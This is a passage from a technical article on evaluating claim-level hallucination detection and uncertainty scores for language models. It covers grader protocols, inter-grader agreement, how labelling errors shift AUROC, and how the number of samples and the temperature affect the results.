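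Relying on Wikipedia also limits the choice of subjects. LongFact, the prompt set released with SAFE, covers 38 topics and was designed for fact-checking by web search. *IUQ* uses 50 hand-picked LongFact subjects, all with their own Wikipedia articles, and grades the claims against those articles with GPT-4o. This makes the labels easier to reproduce but leaves out subjects that have no article.

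### "False" and "not supported by this source"

A grader now has to decide whether each of the three Tornquist claims is true. The Oslo claim is easy to reject because, according to the reference biography, she studied in Copenhagen. The date may be harder to judge. Suppose the biography dates her first book to 1949 and its English translation to 1952. A strict grader would reject the claim that the book appeared in 1952, but a lenient one might accept it because the translation came out that year.

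Min and colleagues' annotators faced a similar problem with the claim that Tim Fischer was Australia's ambassador to the Holy See from 2009 to 2012. The text of Fischer's Wikipedia article supported the claim, but a table on the same page listed 2008 as the start of the term. FActScore assumes that the source doesn't contradict itself, that whether it supports a fact is never debatable, and that every fact matters equally. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three assumptions.

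The biography doesn't mention a medal, and in this example the model made it up. But if Tornquist had received the medal and the biographer had left it out, the grader would see the same text. To find out how often such unsupported facts are true, Min and colleagues took 30 facts that Wikipedia didn't support from ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people and searched the rest of the web for them. Three were true, including the publication of a memoir by Hibo Wardere. This 10% rate is very uncertain because the sample is so small, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 27%.

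With web evidence, most unsupported claims are ones that nothing contradicts. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims from many kinds of text with search results:

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 3% |
| Inconclusive | 135 | 42% |

VeriScore combines the last two rows into one "unsupported" label. Only 9 of its 144 unsupported claims, or 6%, conflicted with the evidence. The result is clearer for Wikipedia biographies. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from the search-based system PerplexityAI, and 13 were each contradicted by a single Wikipedia sentence. Another seven were missing from a page that should have mentioned them if they were true. A film's absence from a complete list of an actor's films is stronger evidence that the actor wasn't in it than its absence from a three-paragraph article.

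Bouchard and colleagues' grader checks each claim against one Wikipedia article. It returns "No" both when the article contradicts the claim and when the article doesn't contain it, and its instructions rule out inferences beyond what the article states. In their results, "false" therefore means that the article does not directly support the claim.

This matters especially for consistency scores because the score and the label can be wrong for the same reason. Four of the five sampled responses omit the cello, and a short encyclopedia article might omit it too. The grader would then label the cello claim false, the claim's low score would count as a successful detection, and the measured AUROC would rise.

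### How well the protocols agree with people

The main differences between the protocols are these:

| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | Every fact | Every fact, minus those an LLM finds irrelevant | Verifiable events and states only |
| Pronouns | Left in place | An LLM rewrites each claim | The extractor reads the surrounding sentences |
| Evidence | The subject's Wikipedia article | Google Search | Up to ten Google results |
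| Material for comparison with people | Biographies | FActScore's biographies | Eight kinds of text |

FActScore's best-known accuracy figure is an error rate below 2%, but this refers to the overall share of supported facts. A grader can get the total right while mislabelling many individual facts, provided that its mistakes in each direction cancel out. The results on ChatGPT's biographies, where people found 58.3% of facts supported, show how different the two kinds of accuracy can be. F1 here measures how well each grader identified the unsupported facts:

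| Grader | Estimated share supported | F1 for unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-based, with a second check on word probabilities | 58.7% | 70.5 |
| ChatGPT, with retrieved passages | 65.1% | 80.2 |
| Label every fact unsupported | 0% | 58.3 |

The LLaMA-based grader estimated the total almost exactly, but ChatGPT judged individual facts better. ChatGPT's total was too high because it tended to accept unsupported facts. A test of consistency scores compares individual claims, so F1 is the relevant measure. The LLaMA-based grader's error rate, below 2%, is for the total, so it is weak evidence that the grader labels individual facts correctly.

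VeriScore's best open-weight grader reached an F1 of 0.84 against human verdicts on the 320 claims. This figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers used the same claims to help choose the version of the grader. The grader and the people also read the same search results, so the comparison tests how well the grader reads evidence, not whether the evidence is right.

SAFE's developers compared it with people only on FActScore's biographies, as Song and colleagues point out, so its accuracy on other subjects is less certain. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google searches with Wikipedia searches and compared the results. The correlation between the two versions was 0.93 for the number of supported claims and 0.82 for the number of unsupported ones. The choice of source therefore made more difference for unsupported claims, which are the most important to label correctly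 when testing error detection.

A more recent comparison shows that two systems' scores for whole answers can correlate well even when the systems often disagree about individual claims. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to extract and grade all the claims in an answer at once. The model's scores for whole answers correlated at 0.80 with VeriScore's. When individual claims were compared, it matched both the claim and the label in 66% of cases, gave a different label in 17.6% and missed the claim in 15%. The two systems therefore disagreed about roughly one in five of the claims that both found. GPT-4o, given only a few examples, reached a correlation of 0.33 on the same task and missed 71% of the claims. Extracting and grading in one step was evidently much harder for it than grading one claim at a time.

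### Agreement between graders

Two graders can agree often by chance. If each accepts 90% of claims at random, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of claims on which the graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each grader accepts a claim. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, as with the two random graders.

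Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade claims and sentences that Gemini 2.5 Flash had already labelled. For each of four models that had written the answers, they drew 200 claims that Gemini had accepted and 200 it had rejected, and did the same with sentences. On the claims from Gemini's own answers, the two graders agreed 91.8% of the time. Chance agreement is 50% because the sample was balanced, so kappa is (0.918 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.84. Across the four models, kappa was 0.78 to 0.84 for claims and 0.63 to 0.70 for sentences, which can mix true and false claims.

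The balanced sample raises kappa slightly. In the actual biographies, Gemini accepted 72% of its own claims. If GPT-4o disagreed at the same rates there, kappa would be about 0.79 instead of 0.84.

Kappa also doesn't show whether one grader is stricter than the other. For GPT-4o mini's claims, the published percentages imply that GPT-4o rejected 32 of the 200 claims that Gemini accepted but accepted only 7 of the 200 that Gemini rejected. If those rates held across all of GPT-4o mini's biographies, using GPT-4o as the grader would lower the model's measured accuracy from 65% to about 56%.

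The check was partly meant to test whether Gemini favored its own answers. There was little sign of this, since kappa was 0.84 for both Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims and GPT-4o's. GPT-4o also did not accept an unusually large share of its own claims.

Even a kappa of 1 would not establish that the labels are true, because both graders received the same claims and the same Wikipedia articles. If an article omits Wardere's memoir, two graders who read it perfectly would both wrongly reject the claim about the memoir. If the article contains an error, both would accept a claim that repeats it. Graders can also share a prejudice. Min and colleagues describe several automatic graders that accepted the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although Wikipedia called him Canadian. To expose such errors, people would need to check at least a sample of the claims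 against other sources.

### Refusals and irrelevant facts

Models sometimes decline to answer, and a refusal contains no claims to label. Min and colleagues removed refusals before grading, which left 99.5% of InstructGPT's biographies but only 85.8% of ChatGPT's. If a model refuses mainly when it has little information about a subject, its remaining subjects will be easier than those of a model that always answers. The two models' results then cover different people, even though both received the same prompts.

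Refusals among the sampled responses cause a different problem. *IUQ* excludes them to avoid introducing bias through manual handling, but a refusal may be a sign of uncertainty. Suppose a model makes the Oslo claim when it first writes about Tornquist, then is asked five more times, refuses four times and repeats the claim once. The claim scores 1/5 if the refusals count as responses that don't support it, but 1/1, the highest possible score, if they are excluded and only one response is left.

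The treatment of irrelevant facts can also change a result substantially. Min and colleagues' annotators set these facts aside without checking them, but judging by the published percentages, they still counted against the model. PerplexityAI had 64.9% supported facts, 11.1% unsupported and 14.8% irrelevant, with refusals making up the rest. Its reported accuracy was 71.5%. Without the irrelevant facts, it would have been 64.9/76.0, or about 85%. In a test of consistency scores, this choice determines whether a true but irrelevant statement counts as an error that a low score should detect.

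### Human and automatic labelling

Labelling claims by hand is expensive. Min and colleagues paid freelance fact-checkers $15 to $25 an hour, which came to about $4 per biography. Bouchard and colleagues' experiments covered 4,500 original responses with about 114,000 claims. At $4 per response, labelling every response once would have cost $18,000.

Automatic labelling can also be expensive and slow. In 2024, Song and colleagues spent $1,038 grading 400 answers with closed models, or about $2.60 per answer, before they trained open-weight replacements. Rajendhran and colleagues counted about 60 requests per answer for VeriScore: 14 to extract claims, 23 searches and 23 verdicts. Each answer took around 100 seconds. Their one-step model was 6.6 times as fast, but it introduced disagreements over individual claims.

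Human labels are an imperfect standard. In Min and colleagues' study, two annotators gave the same label to 96% of the facts from InstructGPT, 90% of those from ChatGPT and 88% of those from PerplexityAI. Of the disagreements, 21% were plain mistakes, and most of the others concerned facts whose support was debatable. In Song and colleagues' study, three annotators all agreed on 82% of 50 claims, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.73.

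The two LLM graders in Bouchard and colleagues' check agreed on 89% to 92% of claims, about as often as people do, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because the samples and labels differed. People can also notice that the article is about someone else, or consult other sources, and agreement rates don't capture this advantage. A sensible approach is to have a model label the full set and people check a random sample, including claims on which two models agree.

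Another way to get reliable labels is to restrict the questions. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses about 4,000 prompts that specify what the answer must cover, such as a film's director, running time and release date. Each item has a reference answer from Wikidata, and GPT-4o compares the model's answer with it. "Incorrect" then usually means that the two answers differ, rather than just that an article doesn't mention the claim. Every sampled response should also address the same items, so omissions would interfere less with consistency scores. But the labels cover only what the prompt requests and Wikidata records, so a detail that the model adds unasked, such as Tornquist's cello, would have no label.

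## How labelling errors change the measured result

Every labelling method mislabels some claims, which can raise or lower the measured AUROC. Errors unrelated to the consistency score move AUROC toward 0.5 by a calculable amount. Errors that depend on the score can also raise it, making a mediocre method look excellent.

### Random errors

Let *a* be the share of claims labelled true that are really false, and *b* the share of claims labelled false that are really true. Let *A* be the AUROC that perfect labels would give. Labelling errors are random here if, among claims that are really true, the mislabelled ones have the same distribution of scores as the correctly labelled ones, and the same holds among claims that are really false.

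AUROC compares a claim labelled true with a claim labelled false. Behind those labels there are four possibilities:

| The claim labelled true is really | The claim labelled false is really | How often | Chance that the claim labelled true scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | *A* |
| True | True | (1 − *a*)*b* | 0.5 |
| False | False | *a*(1 − *b*) | 0.5 |
| False | True | *ab* | 1 − *A* |

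In the two middle rows both claims are of the same kind, so each is equally likely to score higher. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

measured AUROC = (1 − *a* − *b*)*A* + (*a* + *b*)/2

and subtracting 0.5 from both sides gives a form that is easier to use:

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − *a* − *b*)(*A* − 0.5)

Suppose 750 of 1,000 claims are true, and a grader mislabels a random 10% of the true claims and a random 10% of the false ones. It labels 700 claims true, of which 25 are false, and 300 claims false, of which 75 are true. The error rate is *a* = 25/700 ≈ 0.04 among claims labelled true and *b* = 75/300 = 0.25 among claims labelled false. These errors multiply the AUROC's distance from 0.5 by 1 − *a* − *b* ≈ 0.71, so a real AUROC of 0.85 is measured as 0.5 + 0.71 × 0.35 ≈ 0.75.

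Most of that loss comes from *b*. True claims are common, so a tenth of them makes up a large part of the smaller group labelled false. The measured AUROC therefore depends on the base rate even though the real one does not. With the same 10% error rate and a real AUROC of 0.85:

| Share of claims really true | *a* | *b* | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 75% | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
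| 90% | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 95% | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

A grader with fixed error rates will make factual errors look harder to detect in an accurate model's output than in a less accurate model's, even if consistency scores detect them equally well in both.

Graders that check only for agreement with a reference probably increase *b*. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares automatic labels with human judgements of 900 question-and-answer pairs. When labels were based on strict faithfulness to the reference, most of the errors were correct answers marked as hallucinations. In Min and colleagues' small check of biographies, about 10% of the unsupported facts were true. A *b* of 0.10 with no other errors would turn 0.85 into 0.82, but given the uncertainty in the 10% estimate, the result could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84.

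The formula comes from Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. They first prove the same relation for balanced error, the average of a classifier's error rates on the two classes, and then write AUROC in terms of balanced error averaged over thresholds. They conclude that the score with the highest AUROC on the faulty labels also has the highest on clean ones, so knowing *a* and *b* isn't necessary for choosing the best score. Likewise, when consistency methods are tested on the same claims and *a* + *b* is below 1, random labelling errors leave their order unchanged, apart from chance variation, but narrow the gaps between them. In the 75% case, true AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.80 become 0.75 and 0.71.

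Ielanskyi and colleagues derive a version with a single error rate *p*, in which the measured AUROC is (1 − 2*p*)*A* + *p*, where *A* is the true AUROC. For the worked case it gives 0.78 rather than 0.75, because the derivation assumes equal numbers of true and false claims. Amit and colleagues make the same assumption in an appendix and get the same result, expressed as a loss of *p*(2*A* − 1), which they confirmed by simulation. With 10% of labels wrong, a perfect AUROC would be measured as 0.90, and a chance-level AUROC of 0.50 would not change. They also calculate that, in the worst case, *e* wrong labels in a balanced set of *N* items can shift AUROC by at most about 2*e*/*N*. Ten wrong labels in 1,000 could therefore shift it by about 0.02, though random errors would lower a true AUROC of 0.85 by only 0.007.

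Labelling errors can lower the measured AUROC of an uncertainty score only slightly if the score is close to guessing, as in *The Alignment Tax* (2026). The paper labelled answers to 790 questions twice, first by word overlap with the reference answers and then with a small LLM. The share of answers labelled correct rose from 25.9% to 54.6%, but the score's AUROC rose only from 0.571 to 0.599. The paper takes the rise in AUROC as confirmation that label quality matters, but this is hard to tell from these figures because the 95% intervals overlap.

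Random errors also distort calibration. If a grader mislabels 10% of claims at random, it will label as true only 86% of the claims with a perfectly calibrated score of 0.95 (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). The score will then look overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom, and recalibrating it on these labels would make its calibration worse. Conformal thresholds are even more sensitive to labelling errors, because one true claim wrongly labelled false can push the safe threshold for a whole answer above that claim's score. In an answer with 18 true claims, the chance that none is mislabelled is only 15% (0.9¹⁸).

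### Errors that depend on the score

The seven Tornquist claims show how much the measured result depends on which labels are wrong. In each of the last two rows below, the grader accepts one false claim and rejects one true claim.

| Labelling errors | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.79 |
| Accepts Oslo, rejects the cello | 1.00 |
| Accepts the medal, rejects "botanist" | 0.29 |

Unfortunately, the errors in the middle row are more plausible, because Oslo sounds right and a short reference article may omit the cello.

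Labelling errors can raise the measured AUROC when they tend to agree with the consistency score. Suppose each claim scores either high or low, and 600 of 750 true claims and 75 of 250 false claims score high. The real AUROC is 0.75. If a grader wrongly accepts 25 of the 75 high-scoring false claims and wrongly rejects 50 of the 150 low-scoring true ones, only 7.5% of the labels are wrong, but the measured AUROC is 0.84. Random errors at the same rate would have given 0.69.

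Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, analyze this effect in general terms, using the four possibilities in the table above. When errors are independent of the score, the chances in the last column stay as they are and every method shrinks by the same factor. When a grader is more likely to wrongly accept an answer that the method is confident about, all four chances rise, and the measured AUROC exceeds the real one. The opposite correlation lowers it. The size and direction of the effect differ from method to method, so the order of the methods can change. (The paper calls AUROC "unbiased" in the independent case. This is true of the order but not of the values, which move toward 0.5, as its own appendix shows.)

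A scoring method and a grader normally don't use each other's output, so a correlation between the score and the grader's errors must come from some property of the question or answer that affects both. Santilli and colleagues examine length as such a property.

### Answer length as a shared bias

Many uncertainty scores depend on the length of the answer. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, each below 1, so a longer answer usually gets a lower probability and looks less certain. Some automatic labelling methods also penalize length. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference, in order, and its F1 version penalizes every additional word. Suppose the question is where Edda Tornquist came from, and the reference answer is "Bergen". The answer "Bergen" gets an F1 of 1. "Edda Tornquist came from Bergen" shares one of its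 five words with the reference, which gives a precision of 0.2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.33. With the common threshold of 0.5, this correct answer is labelled wrong. It probably also has a lower probability than the one-word answer, so the mistaken label makes a probability-based score look better at detecting errors than it is.

Santilli and colleagues had four 7-billion-parameter models answer questions from four datasets in one brief sentence each. They tested eight uncertainty methods, including semantic entropy, and labelled the answers with seven correctness functions, ranging from word overlap and text similarity to LLM judges. Changing only the correctness function changed how the methods ranked. The rankings of answer probability, perplexity (a length-adjusted version of it) and classifiers trained on the model's internal states changed the most. As a check, they also used answer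 length alone as an uncertainty score. Length was competitive under the overlap and similarity labels but came last under the LLM judges.

People then labelled 450 of the answers, with four annotators for each. The LLM judges agreed with them best, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that ignores the answer's length. The ranking of the methods was more stable across these labels. The annotators were told to compare each answer with the reference and not to use their own knowledge. Their labels therefore test whether a judge recognizes an equivalent answer, and an error in the reference would lead both the annotators and the judge to label answers incorrectly.

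Length is probably a smaller problem for claims, which are short and fairly uniform. Other biases could still affect both the scores and the labels in claim-level tests, for example if minor details are omitted or if the same NLI classifier is used for scoring and labelling, as in *CLUE*. The experiments on length don't measure the size of those effects, but they show that a shared bias can be strong enough to make a meaningless score appear to perform reasonably well.

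A researcher can also exploit the differences between correctness functions, deliberately or by trying several and reporting the best. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how often each method came in the top three across their question-answering tests. They compared the average over several LLM judges with whichever function favored the method most:

| Uncertainty score | In the top three, average of judges | In the top three, most favorable function |
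|---|---|---|
| Least likely token | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Answer length | 31% | 56% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Semantic entropy, adjusted for length | 56% | 67% |

Some of the disagreement between functions came from how the standard software scores short texts. It returns zero for ROUGE-2 if either text has fewer than two words, and for BLEU if either has fewer than four. Most of the reference answers had only one or two words.

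### Graders that resemble the model

LLM judges reduce the problem of length, but they can share the mistakes of the model they grade. If the model repeats the Oslo claim because many texts in its training data contain the mistake, a grader trained on much the same texts may be prone to it too. The grader should still reject the claim if the reference plainly states that Tornquist studied in Copenhagen. It is more likely to accept the claim when the reference is vague or doesn't cover the point, or when it relies on its own associations, as with the architect whom several graders wrongly accepted as Nigerian. Accepting false claims that have high consistency scores raises the measured AUROC.

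Santilli and colleagues warn of a more direct link, in which one LLM both supplies the uncertainty score and judges correctness. They expect the resulting inflation to be limited because good judges make few errors. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports evidence of this inflation in a benchmark of answers based on retrieved documents, where the detectors include two LLM-based versions of SelfCheckGPT. The LLM-based detectors looked better when the test labels also came from an LLM than they did on clean labels. When the researchers flipped labels at random, the detectors looked worse.

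Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o check Gemini's labels on a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims. If GPT-4o were always right, the shares of accepted and rejected claims that it overturned would be *a* and *b*. Because the sample was evenly split, 1 − *a* − *b* equals Cohen's kappa, so the reported kappas of 0.78 to 0.84 would be the factors by which random errors shrink AUROC's distance from 0.5. For the biographies, correcting for a kappa of 0.84 would raise the AUROC of claim-response entailment from 0.79 to 0.85 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.72 to 0.76 for GPT-4o.

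But this correction is too large, because some of the disagreements must be GPT-4o's own mistakes. The graders disagreed on 8.2% of Gemini's claims. At least one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates must average at least 4.1%. If their errors were independent and equally frequent, each would be wrong about 4.3% of the time, and both would be wrong about the same claim only 0.2% of the time. If they also shared a set of mistakes covering another 5% of claims, they would still agree on about 92% of claims, and comparing their labels would not reveal the shared mistakes.

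With a second grader's labels, the researcher can recalculate AUROC and check whether disagreements cluster among high-scoring or low-scoring claims, which kappa doesn't show. Clustering would suggest that the labelling errors are not random. A lack of clustering would be weaker evidence that they are random, because graders who make the same error don't disagree.

### Labels that need no grader

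SALT, the benchmark by Amit and colleagues, avoids the problem by using tasks for which a program can compute the entire answer in advance. Its main results come from six tasks:

| Task | What the model has to write | Items |
|---|---|---|
| DNA translation | The complement of a DNA sequence | 28,972 |
| Kronecker product | Every entry of one matrix multiplied by every entry of another | 8,618 |
| First-order logic | The truth values that follow from a set of formulas | 8,410 |
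| Words collection | All words of one category in a passage, such as colors, in order | 6,000 |
| Code | The output of a Python function for a given input | 1,934 |
| Matrix multiplication | The entries of the product of two matrices | 863 |

Each task counts equally in the averages. Two more tasks, mazes and the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, have separate results because not every model completed them. The program can generate new problems without limit, so models can't have memorized the answers. Amit and colleagues tested 55 models, 15 of them reasoning models. The open models range from half a billion to 358 billion parameters, and the closed ones include GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

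Even with exact labels, the confidence scores often did little better than chance within an answer. When Amit and colleagues pooled items from all answers, whole lines, such as the rows of a matrix, were clearly easier to rank than single items. The scores of correct and incorrect items overlapped heavily. Scores based on token probabilities did better than stated confidence, and the sum of the log-probabilities of an item's tokens worked best.

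Reasoning models gave more accurate answers than otherwise identical models, but their confidence scores were worse at ranking correct items above incorrect ones. The paper's main text reports a relative fall in AUROC of 23%, while an appendix gives a median of about 5%. Labelling errors can't explain the fall, because the paper used computed answers. They could have explained it with an ordinary grader, since they lower the measured AUROC most when nearly everything is correct.

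SALT's labels still depend on a matching rule. A program compares items by position, so if the right answer is "red blue green" and the model writes "blue green", both words count as wrong. The model may reasonably have assigned those words a high probability, and the high scores then count against the method. When Amit and colleagues used an algorithm to align the two sequences first, measured accuracy rose, most noticeably in the logic task. They kept the strict rule for their main results because a correct number in the wrong place in a matrix is still an error. They suggest that sensitivity to position may partly explain the gap between items and lines.

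It is unclear how far these results apply to consistency scores. SALT tests token probabilities and stated confidence, not sampling. Its tasks require computation, copying or deduction, while a biography requires the model to recall facts about the world. Weak ranking of matrix entries is therefore only indirect evidence about claims such as "Tornquist came from Bergen". SALT could easily be extended to test consistency scores by sampling several answers to each problem.

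### Checking and correcting the labels

Researchers have only imperfect labels for encyclopaedic claims. The most common safeguard is for people to check a small sample, but this can provide little reassurance. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports one mismatch with an LLM judge in an inspection of 100 outputs. Even if the judge had graded all 100, the result would be compatible with an error rate of about 5%. At that rate, with 75% of claims true, a real AUROC of 0.85 would appear as 0.80. *HALP* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, used 200 examples and three annotators, and its judge matched their consensus 97% of the time. That is better evidence, but a single percentage doesn't show whether the errors are among the items the judge accepted or those it rejected. If the judge had accepted 150 of the 200, the factor 1 − *a* − *b* would be 0.96 if all six errors were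 among the accepted items and 0.88 if all six were among the rejected ones.

Using several graders makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary choice of judge. Ielanskyi and colleagues obtained 14 verdicts on each answer by varying the judge model, its instructions and its temperature. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC was as high as 0.04, which is enough to change the order of similar methods. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend calculating AUROC separately for each judge and averaging the results. Averaging makes the figure more stable but does not undo the shrinkage toward 0.5, which is already present in each judge's AUROC. A majority vote would reduce the labelling errors if they were independent. For example, if three graders were each wrong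 10% of the time, their majority verdict would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. Neither averaging nor voting removes an error that most of the graders share.

Checking the questions on which judges disagree is also an easy way to find faulty reference answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues read the 15 questions from the TriviaQA dataset that divided their judges most, and found obvious problems in most of them. The correct answer to one was a Canadian-born actor, but the accepted answers were all names for Sutherland, a district in Scotland.

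If people have checked enough labels to estimate *a* and *b*, a researcher can reverse the formula:

real AUROC = 0.5 + (measured AUROC − 0.5) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

Suppose people check 100 claims labelled true and 100 labelled false, and find 3 wrong labels in the first group and 25 in the second. A measured AUROC of 0.75 then corresponds to a real AUROC of about 0.85, but uncertainty in the two error rates alone gives a range of roughly 0.81 to 0.90. Such checks are usually needed because, as Menon and colleagues point out, the error rates can't in general be worked out from the faulty labels alone.

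The correction also assumes that the errors are random, and it can do harm if they aren't. In the example with two scores, the grader's errors raised AUROC from 0.75 to 0.84. There *a* is 0.03 and *b* is 0.18, so the formula would "correct" 0.84 to 0.93, even farther from the truth. The remedy is to check a random sample from each combination of label and score:

| Label and score | Claims | Share of labels that people would find wrong |
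|---|---|---|
| True, high | 625 | 4% |
| True, low | 100 | 0% |
| False, high | 50 | 0% |
| False, low | 225 | 22% |

Switching the labels of 4% of the first group and 22% of the last restores the original counts and the real AUROC of 0.75. Estimating an error rate for each group takes more checking than estimating a single rate, and the people checking need sources other than the one the grader used.

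## How many samples and how many labelled claims a test needs

A test has random error even if every label is correct, because each claim's score depends on the particular *m* responses sampled, and the AUROC depends on the particular people or topics the researchers asked about. Sampling more responses per prompt makes the scores more precise, but making the AUROC more precise mainly requires more prompts.

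### The error in one claim's score

Suppose a model would support a claim in a share *r* of all the answers it could give to a prompt. Each sampled response is an independent draw, so it supports the claim with probability *r*, and a single yes-or-no verdict has variance *r*(1 − *r*). Averaging *m* verdicts divides the variance by *m*. The standard error of the agreement rate is therefore

SE = √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*m*)

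| Long-run agreement rate *r* | *m* = 5 | *m* = 10 | *m* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Halving the sampling error in the estimated share of responses that support a claim takes four times as many responses. Four of the five sampled responses support the claim that Tornquist came from Bergen, but a 95% confidence interval for the long-run share runs from 28% to 99%. With 16 supporting responses out of 20, the interval would still run from 56% to 94%.

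Scores built from an NLI model's probabilities vary less than yes-or-no verdicts with the same average, so the formula gives an upper limit on their sampling error. The formula covers only random variation in which responses are sampled. If the NLI model misclassifies a claim the same way every time, sampling more responses won't correct the mistake.

### Why AUROC levels off

As *m* grows, each score approaches the claim's long-run rate *r*, and AUROC approaches a ceiling, which is the value that the exact rates would give. If a model makes the same false claim in 90% of its answers, a thousand responses will estimate that rate precisely, but the claim will still rank above many true ones.

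A hypothetical mix of claims shows how quickly performance reaches its ceiling. Suppose three quarters of the true claims have a long-run rate of 0.9, and the rest, which are details that most answers omit, have a rate of 0.2. Among the false claims, a quarter have a rate of 0.9 and three quarters have a rate of 0.2.

| Sampled responses | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.675 | 0.737 | 0.747 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

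Three responses are usually enough to tell a rate of 0.9 from one of 0.2, but the curve would rise more slowly if the rates were closer together. Adding more responses can't correct a misleading rate.

Tests on long answers have produced similarly shaped curves. When Bouchard and colleagues compared claims with whole responses, AUROC rose by about 0.05 to 0.07 between one sampled response and three, and typically by less than 0.01 beyond five. Extra responses added little or nothing when a score was close to guessing, as matched non-contradiction was on the science and geography prompts. The researchers conclude that five responses are typically enough, which would halve the comparisons in their main experiments. They didn't test this for graph scores or for questions about claims.

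*IUQ* also reports that AUROC for GPT-4o's long answers depended noticeably on the number of samples. Its sample counts need adjusting before comparison with other studies because they include the response that the claim comes from. With five responses, a claim therefore scores at least 0.2 if the model marks the claim as supported by that response. Only the other four responses provide new evidence, so *m* is 4 in the terms used here.

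SelfCheckGPT had already shown diminishing returns from extra samples. The prompt variant's average passage scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.783 with human judgements of GPT-3's passages when it used 20 samples per passage, and 0.765 when it used four. Five times as many samples therefore raised the correlation by less than 0.02. This probably understates the effect on individual sentences, because each passage score averages over about eight sentences, which removes some of the noise. Manakul and colleagues found that the word-counting variant needed the most samples before it levelled off, which makes sense because a few texts give a poor estimate of how often a model uses a rare word.

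Calibration benefits from extra samples for longer than ranking does. For a claim with label *y*, the expected Brier score is

(*r* − *y*)² + *r*(1 − *r*)/*m*

The second term is noise. It can be as large as 0.05 with five responses, 0.025 with ten and 0.0125 with twenty. These amounts matter because claim-response entailment never beat a constant prediction by more than 0.04 in Bouchard and colleagues' tests. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found the same difference for short answers. A Llama model's AUROC hardly changed between 5 and 25 samples, while its calibration kept improving up to about 10.

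### Temperature

Temperature affects both the long-run rate *r* and how precisely the samples estimate it. At temperatures near zero, the answers are too similar for comparison to be useful, and at very high temperatures, they start to vary even on facts the model has learned well.

For long answers, the evidence on temperature comes mainly from Zhang and colleagues, who varied it when testing LUQ. The correlation between LUQ scores and the accuracy of the answers was weak at low temperatures, strengthened as the temperature rose, and then levelled off or weakened again. They suggest that very diverse responses leave too many sentences without support. Bouchard and colleagues used a single temperature throughout. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of long answers to scientific questions, also does not compare temperatures, which would have taken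 685,000 generations per temperature. It argues that the comparison would add little because temperature mainly changes how much the responses vary, but consistency scores measure that variation, and other studies have found that it matters.

The largest effect appeared in function calls, the short structured commands a model uses to operate other software. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) tested a version of semantic entropy with 10 samples. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduced AUROC by up to 0.09. Raising it to 1.5 added up to 0.04, but higher temperatures undid the gain. Tripling the number of samples to 30 added about 0.01 to 0.03, and 40 samples did no better than 30.

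*Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) tested a small Llama model on short trivia questions and reports that SelfCheckGPT's AUROC rose from 0.842 at temperature 0.6 to 0.862 at 0.8 and 0.874 at 1.0. Semantic entropy's AUROC barely changed, at 0.816, 0.826 and 0.821. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) compared five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. At higher temperatures, the answers to a question generally all had the same meaning less often, but AUROC didn't consistently improve, and the best temperature depended on the dataset. A temperature of about 1 is a sensible starting point, though these results don't establish that it is best for biographies.

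Lowering the temperature to make a test less noisy can have the opposite effect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example with true-or-false questions, where a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model would get each question either always right or always wrong. This would remove the variation between runs but triple the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and only more questions could reduce the resulting error.

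### Beam search instead of sampling

When answers are short, random draws often repeat. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, drew ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model. For answers of two to four tokens, about 30% to 50% of the draws repeated an earlier one. Black-box methods use this repetition to tell that an answer is probable, but anyone who can see the token probabilities can read that off directly.

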